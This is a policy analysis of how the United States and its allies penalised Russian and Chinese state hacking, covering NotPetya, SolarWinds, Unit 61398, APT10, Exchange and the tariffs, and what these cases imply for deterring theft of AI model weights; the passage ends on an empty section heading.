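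Much harsher sanctions followed on 6 April 2018, when the Treasury listed seven Russian oligarchs and companies they controlled, including the aluminium producer Rusal. On the next trading day, Rusal's shares lost about half their value and the Moscow stock market fell by more than 8%. The Treasury cited "malicious cyber activities" as one reason, along with Crimea, eastern Ukraine, Syria and attempts to subvert Western democracies. If even a small part of the loss was due to NotPetya, that part was far greater than every other penalty for the attack. Some of the loss was temporary, because the Treasury lifted the sanctions on Rusal in January 2019 after its main owner gave up control.

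The European Union took longer, sanctioning the GRU's Main Centre for Special Technologies on 30 July 2020, 37 months after the attack. The sanctions covered both NotPetya and an earlier attack on Ukraine's power grid, according to Vumetric's *EU Sanctions on Russian, Chinese 'Cyber Attackers'* (2020). The EU also sanctioned four Russian officers that day, but over the OPCW operation. Its penalty for NotPetya was therefore an asset freeze on one military unit, which is unlikely to keep money in European banks.

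In October 2020 American prosecutors charged six officers of the same GRU unit, Unit 74455. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020), their malware had cost just three of its victims nearly $1 billion. The charges also covered attacks on the 2017 French election and the 2018 Winter Olympics. *Summary* (Fry and Rebo, 2020) dates the operations in the indictment from November 2015 to October 2019, so some came after the accusation and sanctions of early 2018. One defendant, Anatoliy Kovalev, was also among the twelve officers Mueller had charged two years earlier.

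### The package of 15 April 2021

American officials moved faster after SolarWinds. SolarWinds made Orion, a program that large organisations use to monitor their networks. Officers of the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, slipped malware into Orion's updates, which gave them a possible way into more than 16,000 computer systems. They then chose a much smaller number to spy on. The security company FireEye found the operation in December 2020 after discovering that hackers had stolen its own tools. On 13 December, US agencies ordered federal offices to disconnect Orion, and in early January they said the hackers were probably Russian. The US formally accused the SVR on 15 April 2021, 123 days after the order to disconnect Orion.

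President Biden announced penalties for several offences the same day. The White House and the Treasury gave these reasons for them:

| Measure | Official reason |
|---|---|
| Naming the SVR and publishing its methods | SolarWinds and other SVR hacking |
| Sanctions on six Russian technology companies | Support for Russian intelligence services' hacking, including SolarWinds |
| Ban on American banks buying new rouble bonds from the Russian state | Six kinds of conduct, including hacking, election interference and violations of other states' territory |
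| Expulsion of ten Russian diplomats | No single offence; some worked for Russian intelligence |
| Sanctions on 32 people and organisations | Interference in the 2020 election |
| Sanctions on eight people and organisations | The occupation of Crimea |

Only the first two were clearly consequences of hacking. SecurityWeek's *US Expels Russian Diplomats, Imposes Sanctions for Hacking* described the sanctions on the six companies as the first retaliation against the Kremlin for SolarWinds.

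Some of these companies had closer ties to the operation than others. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Russia with Sweeping New Sanctions Authority* (2021) said that four of the six had worked for the SVR, and linked the other two, ERA Technopolis and Positive Technologies, to the GRU and the FSB. Under Biden's new Executive Order 14024, the Treasury could sanction a company for operating in Russia's technology sector, without showing that it had taken part in SolarWinds.

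The Treasury did not sanction the SVR itself that day, although Nextgov's *The Hack Roundup* (2021) reported that it had. Prosecutors did not announce charges against any SVR officers. The SVR, which had carried out the operation, suffered public exposure, the loss of some methods that American agencies published, and trouble for a few of its contractors. It may also have lost some officers in Washington, since the ten expelled diplomats included intelligence officers, but the White House did not say which service they belonged to.

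The White House said it might also restrict Russian software and technology in American supply chains, but it did not include such restrictions in the package. The Commerce Department first used that power against a Russian company in June 2024, when it prohibited sales of Kaspersky's antivirus software. Axios' *U.S. imposes sweeping sanctions targeting Russian economy* reported that officials again hinted in April 2021 at steps that would "remain unseen", so the public list may leave out something that hurt the SVR more.

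Executive Order 14024 had a greater effect later. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Biden Administration Announces Expansion of Sanctions Against Russia* (2021), called the immediate measures relatively limited but thought they prepared the ground for further sanctions. Those sanctions came after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, when the Treasury used the order for most of its new designations. They were far heavier than anything the United States had imposed for hacking.

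### Did the debt ban hurt?

The restriction on government bonds was the only item in the package that could have affected Russia's whole economy. Since August 2019, after the Salisbury poisoning, American banks had been barred from buying new Russian government bonds in dollars or other foreign currencies. From 14 June 2021 the new rule also covered rouble bonds, which made up over 80% of the government's debt, according to the White House press secretary, Jen Psaki. An unnamed official predicted a "broader chilling effect" that would weaken the rouble, raise inflation and slow growth. Jim Langevin, a Democratic congressman who specialised in cyber policy, said the restriction would "severely limit" Russia's ability to borrow.

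The ban was easy to get around because it covered only the primary market, where a government sells new bonds. An American bank could still buy those bonds from a Russian bank soon afterwards. The law firm Mayer Brown called the ban a modest expansion of the existing rules, which already stopped American banks from lending to the Russian state in currencies other than the rouble.

Investors seem to have agreed. The rouble fell by up to about 2% on 15 April as news of the sanctions spread, then recovered much of the loss once traders saw the terms. When the ban took effect in June, the rouble was worth more against the dollar than on the day of the announcement. The yield on ten-year government bonds, the annual return investors demand for holding them, stayed near 7%.

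These movements are weak evidence of the ban's effect, because other things were also moving the rouble and bond yields. Russia had massed troops on Ukraine's border and then said it would withdraw some of them, oil prices were rising, and the Russian central bank was raising interest rates. Traders had also expected sanctions for weeks, so part of the effect may have come before the announcement. But the ban clearly didn't cause anything like the panic of April 2018.

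The ban may have cost Russia little. If it raised the interest rate on new bonds by a tenth of a percentage point, Russia would have paid an extra billion roubles a year, then about $13 million, for every trillion roubles it borrowed. Russia was borrowing between two and three trillion roubles a year, so even an increase of half a percentage point would have cost less than $200 million a year on one year's borrowing. SolarWinds was also only one of the reasons for the ban.

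### What happened to Positive Technologies

Positive Technologies had more to lose than most Russian targets because it sold network security to companies abroad as well as in Russia, and its researchers regularly reported flaws to Western software makers. The Treasury accused it of supporting the FSB and of hosting conferences where the FSB and GRU recruited hackers. The company denied wrongdoing.

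Soon after the United States sanctioned the Russian security company Positive Technologies in April 2021, Microsoft removed it from a programme that gives security companies early warning of software flaws. In November the US Commerce Department added the company to its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies, for trading in hacking tools. These measures damaged the company's reputation abroad and its hopes of expanding there, though nobody has published a reliable estimate of the lost business.

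The company did well at home. It listed its shares on the Moscow stock exchange in December 2021, eight months after the sanctions, and its revenue roughly doubled in 2022. Much of that growth came after the invasion of Ukraine, when Western competitors left Russia and the government pushed organisations to buy Russian security software, so it is hard to know how the company would have done without the sanctions. They plainly did not ruin it. Losing access to the United States is a limited penalty for a contractor that earns most of its money from Russian customers.

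### Russia's reply in 2021

The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called the American sanctions illegal and said that "the principle of reciprocity" would apply. The next day Russia expelled ten American diplomats. It also barred eight current and former American officials, including the attorney general and the director of the FBI, and restricted American-funded organisations in Russia, as JD Supra's *US Imposes New Sanctions on Russia* reported.

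Russia then forbade the American embassy to employ Russian citizens, which went well beyond matching the expulsions. The embassy dismissed nearly 200 local employees and stopped most visa services. By late 2021 the United States had about 120 staff in Russia, down from some 1,200 at the start of 2017. It had also expelled and excluded many Russian officials over those years, but it had so few staff left in Moscow that it struggled to keep its embassy running. A government considering expelling diplomats over a hack has to expect similar losses.

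### Was SolarWinds ordinary spying?

Many people doubted that Russia deserved any penalty for SolarWinds. The SVR had copied information from government networks, which American intelligence agencies also do abroad. It had not wiped computers, as the GRU did with NotPetya in 2017. Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor and former Justice Department official, argued soon after the discovery that the United States had no principled basis for objecting to a kind of operation it carried out itself. Langevin supported the sanctions, but he too said that SolarWinds looked like traditional espionage, which governments had not previously treated as irresponsible. He urged Biden to explain the new policy.

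Officials gave three main reasons for punishing Russia over SolarWinds anyway. The operation was unusually broad, private companies had to pay for much of the cleanup, and the SVR could have used its access to damage networks "in the blink of an eye". The Treasury also pointed to Russia's history of reckless attacks.

The argument about scale is better than it first looks. The SVR spied on perhaps one in a hundred of the organisations that had installed its malware, but all of those that installed it had to check their systems, and many had to rebuild them. Bribing a single clerk doesn't create that kind of work for thousands of bystanders. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, similarly argued that the operation had undermined trust in the software updates on which everyone's security depends.

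On its own, the argument about possible damage would justify sanctions for almost all cyber espionage, including America's, because nearly any hacker who can read a network can also disrupt it. The argument is more persuasive when combined with Russia's record. The GRU had spread NotPetya through a software update, just as the SVR spread its malware three years later, so a victim who found Russian code in an update could not be sure that the Russians only meant to spy. But this also means that Biden was partly punishing the SVR for what the GRU had done in 2017.

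Biden said that he could have gone further but chose a proportionate response. His administration never drew a clear line between spying it would tolerate and spying it would punish. The reasons it gave for its response would apply less well to the theft of a single file from a single company, even if the file were extremely valuable. A state that wanted to steal model weights quietly could conclude that the SolarWinds response was a warning against breaking into thousands of networks at once, and that a narrower theft would bring a smaller penalty.

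### Splitting one penalty between several offences

The United States announced the April 2021 measures as a bundled package of penalties for several offences, so no part can be assigned to the SolarWinds hack alone. For example, the White House listed six kinds of Russian conduct behind the order that authorised the debt ban. An analyst could defend counting the whole ban as a penalty for SolarWinds, a sixth of it, or none.

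A better approach is to ask what the US government would have done without the hack. It would surely have sanctioned the 32 people and organisations it accused of election interference. It might well have restricted rouble debt too, since senators had proposed this in 2018 as a punishment for election meddling. On his second day in office, Biden ordered a review of Russian conduct that covered SolarWinds, the 2020 election, the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny and reports that Russia had paid the Taliban to attack American troops. Some response was therefore likely even without SolarWinds. The six company listings most clearly depended on hacking, but Treasury officials also cited older GRU and FSB operations to justify them.

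A government has good reasons to respond to several offences with a single package of measures. It can negotiate with its allies once and face only one round of retaliation. One American official said in April 2021 that the United States had "no desire to be in an escalatory cycle with Russia". A large package also lets a president say that he has responded strongly to every offence it covers.

But bundling sanctions for hacking with sanctions for other conduct weakens deterrence. If Russia expected sanctions over Ukraine and its treatment of dissidents whatever its hackers did, it would have avoided very few by calling off a hack. The packages of 2016, 2018 and 2021 gave it little reason to expect otherwise.

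### The GRU and SVR kept hacking

The GRU continued its cyber operations after the sanctions of March 2018. Less than a month later, its officers flew to the Netherlands to hack the OPCW. In October 2019, according to American prosecutors, Unit 74455 attacked thousands of websites in Georgia and disrupted television broadcasts there. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged that the GRU was almost certainly involved in defacing Ukrainian government websites and planting destructive malware in January 2022. The next month, about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, hackers disabled modems on the Viasat satellite network, which the Ukrainian army used. The centre judged that Russia was almost certainly responsible. The attack also affected other countries, cutting off remote control of thousands of wind turbines in Germany.

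No later GRU operation has caused worldwide damage on the scale of NotPetya. The accusations may have made the service more careful, or it may have learned from the harm to Russian companies. It also may not have had such an effective leaked tool again. The public evidence isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

The SVR was running new operations within weeks of the April 2021 sanctions package. In May, Microsoft reported that the hackers behind SolarWinds had taken over an email account belonging to the US Agency for International Development and sent malicious messages from it to about 150 organisations. Later that year they targeted companies that resell and manage cloud services, again trying to reach many victims through one supplier. Kevin Mandia, FireEye's chief executive, had welcomed the April sanctions but warned that they were unlikely to fully deter cyber espionage.

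In late November 2023 the SVR broke into Microsoft. Its hackers guessed the password of an old test account that lacked two-factor authentication, then used the account's permissions to read the emails of senior executives and of security and legal staff, partly to find out what Microsoft knew about them. Microsoft detected the intrusion on 12 January 2024 and publicly blamed the group a week later. In March it said the hackers had also accessed some of its source code, and in April the US government warned that they had copied emails between Microsoft and federal agencies.

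After the Microsoft intrusion, the United States ordered the affected agencies to change passwords and search their systems, but it does not appear to have announced sanctions or charges specifically for the intrusion. It had already imposed thousands of sanctions on Russia over Ukraine and had few ordinary penalties left to add.

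## What did China pay for hacking companies for trade secrets?

China had more to lose from American penalties than North Korea or Russia did. Americans bought more than $460 billion of Chinese goods in 2014, and many Chinese companies depended on American chips, software and customers. Chinese hackers had also spent years copying private companies' files, which makes these cases the closest precedent for the theft of model weights.

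### Charges against five army officers

On 19 May 2014 American prosecutors charged five officers of Unit 61398, a hacking unit of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), with 31 counts including economic espionage. These were the first hacking charges the United States had brought against people it knew to be working for a foreign state. The victims were a steelworkers' union and five companies in nuclear power, metals and solar energy.

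The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations* alleges that one officer stole designs for pipes and their supports from Westinghouse, which was building four nuclear reactors in China. It alleges that another helped take thousands of files from the solar company SolarWorld, including its production costs and its lawyers' advice on a trade dispute with Chinese rivals. Much of what the officers allegedly took was correspondence about negotiations and lawsuits, which is useful only while the dispute lasts. Model weights are more like the pipe designs, because the thief can use them immediately.

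The charges came about eight years after the alleged hacking began in 2006, and fifteen months after the security company Mandiant published a detailed report on Unit 61398 in February 2013. FireEye, which later bought Mandiant, thought the report had given the US government the political support to confront China. The government lost much of that advantage a few months after the report, when Edward Snowden, a former National Security Agency contractor, leaked details of America's own hacking.

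The charges were the only formal penalty. The Christian Science Monitor noted that none of the five officers had appeared in an American court by June 2016. Prosecutors said Chinese state-owned companies stood to benefit from the stolen files, but the Justice Department did not name or charge those companies. In 2016 U.S. Steel, one of the victims, asked a federal trade agency to block imports of steel that Chinese companies had allegedly made with stolen methods, but it dropped that claim the following year.

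China denied the charges and demanded that the United States withdraw them. It also suspended a joint working group on cyber security (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China Reacts Strongly to US Announcement of Indictment Against Chinese Personnel*, 2014) and summoned the American ambassador (DW, *China summons US ambassador*). At about the same time, it banned Microsoft's Windows 8 from government computers. The ban may have been retribution, according to The Diplomat (2014), although China cited security concerns.

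Neither China nor the United States suffered much from the charges in 2014. Six days after they were announced, the Financial Times reported that China had banned its state-owned companies from hiring American consultants such as McKinsey. Cendrowski (2014), in *China attacks, then backs off, U.S. consultants*, called around nearly five months later and found that the consultants were still working for the same clients. American technology companies came under more pressure in China that year, but Segal, in *The Top Five Cyber Policy Developments of 2014*, attributed this partly to Snowden's leaks.

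### The sanctions that Obama did not impose

The United States came close to imposing a heavier penalty in the summer of 2015. Obama's sanctions order of April 2015 covered the theft of trade secrets for commercial gain. At the end of August, Fortune (2015) relayed a Washington Post report that his administration was considering sanctions on Chinese companies and individuals. Paletta and Davis (2015) wrote in *White House Readying Sanctions Plan Against Chinese Firms for Cybertheft* that officials expected to target about five companies. Sanctions would have been a heavier penalty because a large company, unlike an army officer, might well have American customers and bank accounts to lose.

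President Xi Jinping was due in Washington in late September for his first state visit. He sent Meng Jianzhu, his domestic security chief, ahead of him, and Meng's talks with American officials ended in an all-night meeting. The administration then shelved the sanctions, partly to avoid spoiling the visit, but kept them as an option, Hackett (2015) reported in *Obama administration will hold China sanctions after all*. Obama kept up the pressure in public, calling the theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop" on 16 September (Congressional Research Service, *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*).

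On 25 September the two presidents promised that their governments would not "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", in the words of the White House fact sheet. They also set up a hotline and ministerial talks twice a year. No penalty on North Korea or Russia had produced a written promise.

The promise applied only to theft intended to give companies or commercial sectors a competitive advantage. It did not cover spying on governments, such as the theft of security-clearance records on about 22 million Americans. The Obama administration never publicly blamed China for that theft. The promise probably would not cover the theft of model weights for military use either.

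### FireEye's count of Chinese intrusions

The main evidence on whether China kept its word is FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016). The company reviewed 72 hacking groups that it believed were based in China or served Chinese interests. It found 262 network compromises, meaning successful remote entries into a victim's network, from early 2013 to mid-2016. Of these, 182 affected American networks.

FireEye published the monthly figures only as a graph, and press accounts differ on the values it shows. The figures below come from FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016), MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* (2016) and a Washington Post article that the security blog Cybercureme reposted as *Chinese hacking activity down sharply since mid-2014, researchers say*.

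| Month | Active compromises | Account |
|---|---|---|
| February 2013 | More than 60 | Cybercureme |
| September 2013 | Just over 70, given as the peak | MIT Technology Review |
| April 2014 | More than 70 | FCW |
| Start of September 2015 | 10 | MIT Technology Review |
| April 2016 | A handful | Cybercureme |
| May 2016 | Fewer than five | FCW |

FireEye would have reached its total of 262 break-ins within five months if 60 or 70 had been new each month, so its graph must count each intrusion in every month it lasted. Part of the fall could therefore have come from companies removing hackers sooner, rather than from hackers breaking in less often.

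FireEye dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. The steepest drop came in the summer of 2015, according to Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016). FireEye suspected China might have arranged that drop to avoid embarrassment during Xi's visit.

FireEye could count only the intrusions that it or its customers detected, so it could have missed careful hackers. But the director of the National Security Agency also told Congress in April 2016 that hacking from China had declined. FireEye also had no commercial reason to report a decline. That summer it announced that it would lay off about a tenth of its staff, and its executives blamed the drop in Chinese hacking.

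Security companies told Reuters that some Chinese groups had shifted to other countries and were spying more on political and military targets in Russia, Japan, South Korea and the Middle East. Others were still breaking into American companies, including a high-tech company where they were gathering files on navigation software in early 2016.

### Why did the hacking fall?

American officials credited much of the decline to the criminal charges. Several told the Washington Post that the PLA had not substantially resumed commercial theft since May 2014, according to Roll Call's *Chinese Military Reduced American Hacks American After Indictments* (2015). John Carlin, who ran the Justice Department's national security division when it brought the charges, said FireEye's findings validated his strategy. The decline did begin at about the time of the charges, but the officers could avoid trial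 by staying in China. If the charges worked, they probably did so by embarrassing the officers' superiors.

The threat of sanctions cannot have started the decline, because the monthly count had already fallen most of the way from 70 to 10 when newspapers reported the threat in August 2015. The threat may explain the sharp drop that summer, and it is the most likely reason China put its promise in writing. Daniel McWhorter, FireEye's chief intelligence strategist, told MIT Technology Review that China could accept the agreement because it had already changed direction. If he was right, the United States gave up its sanctions in return for China's promise to end hacking it was already phasing out.

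Xi was also reorganising the PLA, and at the end of 2015 he moved its cyber units into a new Strategic Support Force. A FireEye manager suggested to FCW that the upheaval had caused an "administrative lull" in hacking. Sanger (2016) reported in *Chinese Curb Cyberattacks on U.S. Interests, Report Finds* that by June 2016 Unit 61398 appeared to have largely shut down, with its hackers scattered among other units, agencies and companies. The reorganisation came about eighteen months after the decline began, so it can't explain the start of the decline, although Xi had been tightening his control over cyber policy since early 2014.

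Xi's campaign against corruption better explains why the PLA stopped stealing for companies in particular. Some officers may have been selling their services on the side. In 2014, for example, American prosecutors alleged that Unit 61398 had assigned a programmer to build a "secret" database on the steel industry for a state-owned company. Xi wanted his officers to prepare for war rather than run businesses, and by January 2015 investigators were looking into 16 senior officers. James Lewis, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told MIT Technology Review that China was keeping the agreement because it wanted a modern, less corrupt army. The American charges may even have helped Xi identify officers to discipline.

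Part of the apparent decline probably came from a shift to more skilled hackers, who leave fewer traces for a company like FireEye to count. After 2015, the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence agency, took over most economic spying from the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, said the MSS was always technically better than the PLA, according to CyberScoop's *DOJ indictment spotlights China's civilian intel agency*. Kozy (2022) described some of the agency's other advantages in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*. The MSS paid contractors whose work it could deny, got an early look at software flaws that Chinese researchers discovered, and attracted hackers who did not want to live in army dormitories and do physical training.

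The evidence fits a mixture of these causes. Xi wanted to rein in the PLA for his own reasons, and at the same time American pressure made its clumsy, visible thefts more awkward for him. The decline is therefore fairly good evidence that outside pressure can help end a practice that a country's leaders do not much value. We can infer little from it about whether pressure would stop a theft that the leaders themselves ordered, as they might well do with model weights.

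### APT10 and the return of commercial theft

Experts told the journalist Eric Geller that the hacking returned to its previous pace as trade tensions grew after Trump's election. On 20 December 2018 prosecutors charged two Chinese men, Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, as members of a group that security companies call APT10. They worked with the MSS's bureau in Tianjin, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Hackers Associated With The Ministry Of State Security Charged*. The alleged campaign lasted more than a decade and continued into 2018, including during the decline that FireEye had measured.

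APT10 broke into managed service providers, which store and run other companies' data and computers. From inside one provider, the hackers could reach dozens of client companies without attacking each separately, so a count of break-ins understates how many companies were exposed. The group's victims included at least 45 companies, according to Dark Reading's *US Indicts 2 APT10 Members for Years-Long Hacking Campaign* (2018). It also stole personal data on more than 100,000 members of the US Navy, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Two hackers affiliated to Chinese state-backed APT10 accused of breaching U.S. military*.

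Private researchers had described the campaign in April 2017, about 20 months before the charges. DW's *US charges Chinese nationals with hacking* (2018) reported that the Justice Department accused China of breaking the 2015 agreement. Britain and other allies also blamed the MSS. China denied the accusations.

This was a good opportunity to impose the sanctions that Obama had shelved in 2015. The Trump administration had prepared some but held them back for fear of upsetting trade talks with China, according to *U.S. Charges China Intelligence Officers Over Hacking Companies and Agencies* (Volz, O'Keeffe and Davis, 2018). The United States showed similar restraint years later after Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into telephone companies. The European Union did impose sanctions over APT10 in July 2020, on Zhang, another Chinese man and a company in Tianjin.

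The MSS kept using contractors to steal from companies. In July 2020 prosecutors charged two of them over a campaign that began in 2009 and took trade secrets worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Axios' *What to know about the Justice Department's new indictment of Chinese hackers* (2020). In March 2024 they charged seven members of another group, APT31, whose aims included economic espionage. The Treasury sanctioned two of the seven the same day, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Seven Hackers Associated with Chinese Government Charged with Computer Intrusions*. A year later, prosecutors charged hackers who had allegedly stolen data from American defence contractors and sold it to buyers with ties to the Chinese government, according to NCIS's *Joint Investigation Leads to Indictments of Chinese Nationals for Computer Hacking Campaign* (2025).

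### The Section 301 tariffs

The United States had meanwhile taken a much larger measure that was partly about hacking. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 allows the US Trade Representative to impose tariffs on a country whose unfair practices harm American commerce. The Trade Representative opened an investigation into China in August 2017 and published its findings on 22 March 2018.

It found four unfair practices. China pressed foreign companies to hand over technology in return for access to its market, and it restricted the terms on which they could license that technology. It also steered Chinese investors towards foreign companies with valuable technology, and it broke into American companies' networks to steal trade secrets.

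That summer Trump put tariffs of 25% on Chinese goods worth about $50 billion a year. Officials tied that sum to the estimated harm from the practices. China answered with tariffs on American goods, and Trump added more. By September 2019 the American tariffs covered roughly $370 billion of annual imports.

Americans paid most of the cost of the tariffs. In *The Impact of the 2018 Tariffs on Prices and Welfare* (2019), the economists Mary Amiti, Stephen Redding and David Weinstein studied all of Trump's 2018 tariffs, including those on countries other than China. They found that foreign exporters had hardly cut their prices, so American importers and their customers bore almost the whole cost. The US International Trade Commission reached a similar conclusion about the China tariffs in 2023. American farmers also suffered because China stopped buying much of their produce.

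China suffered mainly through lost sales. The International Trade Commission estimated that the tariffs reduced imports of the affected Chinese goods by an average of 13% between 2018 and 2021. The economists Davin Chor and Bingjing Li used satellite images of night-time lights to estimate the damage inside China. Up to 70% of the population lived in places with little or no direct exposure to the tariffs. In the hardest-hit places, home to 2.5% of the population, income per person fell by about 2.5% compared with unaffected areas.

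President Biden kept the tariffs. In May 2024 his trade office published a review of their first four years. The office concluded that China had not ended many of the practices and was still using cyber intrusions to acquire foreign technology. Biden then raised tariffs on a further group of Chinese goods, including electric cars, solar cells and computer chips.

### Were the tariffs a penalty for hacking?

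At least part of the tariffs arguably counts as a penalty for hacking. The trade office named hacking as a ground for them, and years of theft had probably made American companies less willing to defend trade with China. A 13% fall on $370 billion of trade is about $48 billion a year. If hacking accounted for just 1% of that, China lost nearly $500 million in sales a year because of it. This is a rough illustration, since lost sales are not lost profits and Chinese companies sold some of the goods elsewhere. But no sanctions or charges over Chinese hacking came anywhere near that figure.

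The case that China would have faced the tariffs even without the hacking is stronger. Trump had promised tariffs on China during his 2016 campaign, and the other three practices would have given him sufficient grounds. Most of the tariffs came later, in response to China's retaliation. The hacking therefore probably added almost nothing to the penalty, even though the tariffs as a whole were the most expensive measure in any of these cases.

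The tariffs also gave China little reason to stop hacking, because stopping would not have removed them. In January 2020 the two governments signed a trade deal, and Trump halved the tariff on about $120 billion of goods. In return, China promised to buy more American products and strengthen its protection of intellectual property. The deal required China to treat electronic intrusion as trade-secret theft under its own law, but it contained no new promise that the Chinese government itself would stop hacking. China therefore had more reason to expect lower tariffs from buying American goods than from restraining the MSS.

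### Xu Yanjun's six years in custody

Very few intelligence officers were personally affected by these penalties. One was Xu Yanjun, who worked for the MSS in Jiangsu province. He invited engineers from foreign aviation companies to give talks in China, hiding who he worked for, and then pressed them for technical secrets. One engineer worked for GE Aviation, an American company whose jet engines had composite fan blades that rivals had not managed to copy. The company alerted its engineer and cooperated with the FBI, and the engineer arranged to meet Xu in Belgium, where police arrested him on 1 April 2018.

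Belgium extradited Xu that October, the first time any country had sent a Chinese intelligence officer to the United States for trial. A jury convicted him in November 2021, and a year later a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison. Xu mainly recruited people, but prosecutors also connected him to a plot to plant malware on a laptop at a French engine maker's office in China.

Xu did not serve his full sentence. In November 2024 he reportedly returned to China in an exchange in which Beijing freed three Americans. He had spent more than six and a half years in custody, a much harsher consequence than any of the five PLA officers faced. But the exchange showed the MSS that it could get an officer back if China held foreigners whom the other government wanted returned. Its other officers could also avoid arrest by staying in China, as hackers usually can.

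### A chipmaker without American machines

Fujian Jinhua, the chipmaker that the Commerce Department cut off from American suppliers in October 2018, lost more than any other Chinese company in these cases. Prosecutors alleged theft by insiders in its case, not hacking. They said engineers leaving the Taiwanese branch of Micron, an American maker of memory chips, had taken confidential files to UMC, a Taiwanese company developing chips for Jinhua. The later case of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who stole AI secrets, also involved theft by an insider.

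Jinhua was building a factory that would cost more than $5 billion, and it needed American machines to make its chips. After the US Commerce Department put Jinhua on the Entity List, American equipment makers withdrew their engineers and UMC suspended its part of the project. Jinhua had to abandon its plans for mass production for at least several years. UMC pleaded guilty in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine.

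In February 2024 a federal judge acquitted Jinhua, finding that prosecutors had not proved their case. The acquittal did not remove Jinhua from the Commerce Department's export ban list, and by then the ban had been hurting the company for more than five years. The department had not needed to prove theft, because it based the listing on the threat that Jinhua's chips posed to American companies that supplied the military.

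Export controls can therefore punish a company whose guilt the government cannot prove. The United States could have considered similar restrictions on the state-owned companies that Unit 61398 allegedly served, but in 2014 it did not even publish their names.

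## What did China pay for the Exchange compromise and Salt Typhoon?

Before 2021 the United States twice prepared sanctions on Chinese hackers and shelved them, first ahead of Xi's visit in 2015 and again during the 2018 trade talks. Two larger operations followed. In early 2021 hackers working for the MSS broke into Microsoft Exchange email servers at thousands of organisations. By 2024 another Chinese group, which Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon, had broken into the networks of American telephone companies. The United States imposed no sanctions when it blamed China for the Exchange hack. In response to Salt Typhoon, it sanctioned one Chinese contractor, then reportedly dropped a plan to sanction the MSS.

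### The scale of the Exchange compromise

Exchange is software that many organisations use to run their own email. The hackers found four flaws in it that Microsoft did not know about and used them to read mailboxes. They also left web shells, small hidden scripts that let them return and send commands to the server. Microsoft disclosed the flaws and released fixes on 2 March 2021. It blamed a group it called Hafnium, which it judged to be state-sponsored and based in China.

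Other hackers quickly joined in. The security company ESET counted at least ten groups attacking Exchange servers by 10 March. The European Banking Authority took its email offline as a precaution, and Norway's parliament lost data.

Official figures for the damage differ a good deal. The UK government's *UK and allies hold Chinese state responsible for a pervasive pattern* put the number of affected servers at more than 250,000 worldwide, while the White House spoke of tens of thousands of computers and networks. The British figure probably includes vulnerable servers that nobody broke into. According to the Justice Department, the FBI later said the hackers had targeted over 60,000 American organisations and got into more than 12,700. Russia had spied on far fewer organisations through SolarWinds.

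Most of the hackers' losses came from repairs. Microsoft said 92% of its customers had fixed the flaws by the end of March. Web shells remained on hundreds of American computers, and in April a court allowed the FBI to remove them remotely. All this happened before any Western government had formally blamed China.

### Who blamed the Chinese state?

The formal accusations came on 19 July 2021, 139 days after Microsoft's disclosure. When reporters asked about the delay in the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on Malicious Cyber Activity* (2021), an official said the government had wanted high confidence in its findings, technical details that would help network owners and, above all, the support of other governments. American officials had spent months sharing evidence with those governments and inviting them to join.

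Many did, but they did not all make the same accusation. Soesanto, a cyber security researcher at ETH Zurich, compared the texts in detail (Soesanto (2021), in *The 19th of July*). On Exchange, they differed like this:

| Government or organisation | Whom it blamed |
|---|---|
| United States | Hackers affiliated with the MSS |
| Australia and Canada | The MSS |
| United Kingdom and New Zealand | Chinese state-backed groups, without naming the MSS |
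| Norway | Unnamed hackers operating "from China" |
| European Union | Unnamed hackers operating "from the territory of China" |
| NATO | Nobody |

Soesanto thinks the first three rows differ partly because the governments were describing different things. Australia and Canada probably meant only Hafnium's original break-ins, while Britain and New Zealand also meant those by the other Chinese groups that followed. Canada had its own reason to speak up, because the compromise had put several thousand Canadian organisations at risk, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Statement on China's cyber campaigns* (2021).

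The European wording makes a bigger difference. Norway's foreign ministry reproduced the text when it signed up to the declaration a week later (Utenriksdepartementet's *EU-erklæring om Kina* (2021)). The EU asked China not to let hackers use its territory, and to take "reasonably available and feasible steps" to investigate them. A government would say this to a country that had failed to police its criminals. The EU linked two hacking groups, APT40 and APT31, to the theft of intellectual property but did not say whom they worked for. Britain said on the same day as the EU declaration that the MSS was behind both.

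The EU has no procedure for making an accusation on behalf of all its members. Some governments cannot investigate such intrusions themselves, and those that can do not like sharing secret intelligence with 26 others. Even the mild text had lukewarm support. Soesanto checked the Twitter accounts of the 27 foreign ministries and their missions in Brussels and found that nine governments had not mentioned it. Silence on Twitter is weak evidence, since all 27 had let the declaration go out, but it suggests that few governments wanted to be seen leading the accusation.

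NATO's *Statement by the North Atlantic Council in solidarity with those affected* (2021) condemned malicious cyber activity in general but did not specifically condemn Chinese hacking. In it, the allies "acknowledge" the accusations made by America, Britain and Canada, call on "all States, including China" to behave responsibly, and repeat their wish for a constructive dialogue with Beijing. American officials nevertheless told reporters that NATO had condemned Chinese hacking for the first time, and several newspapers repeated the claim. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2021) also overstated the accusations against China by claiming that all the public statements had identified hackers linked to the MSS.

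Washington had spent months assembling a broad coalition, but only a handful of its governments were willing to say that the Chinese state was responsible for the Exchange compromise. This matters because reputation was nearly all that China stood to lose that day.

China called the accusations "groundless" and said the United States did worse. Its foreign ministry spokesman responded to the Americans and their allies at his press conference the next day but did not mention the EU's declaration. Norway summoned the Chinese ambassador, and his embassy asked to see the evidence. China had little to retaliate against and does not seem to have responded with anything more than words.

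### Charges over a different campaign

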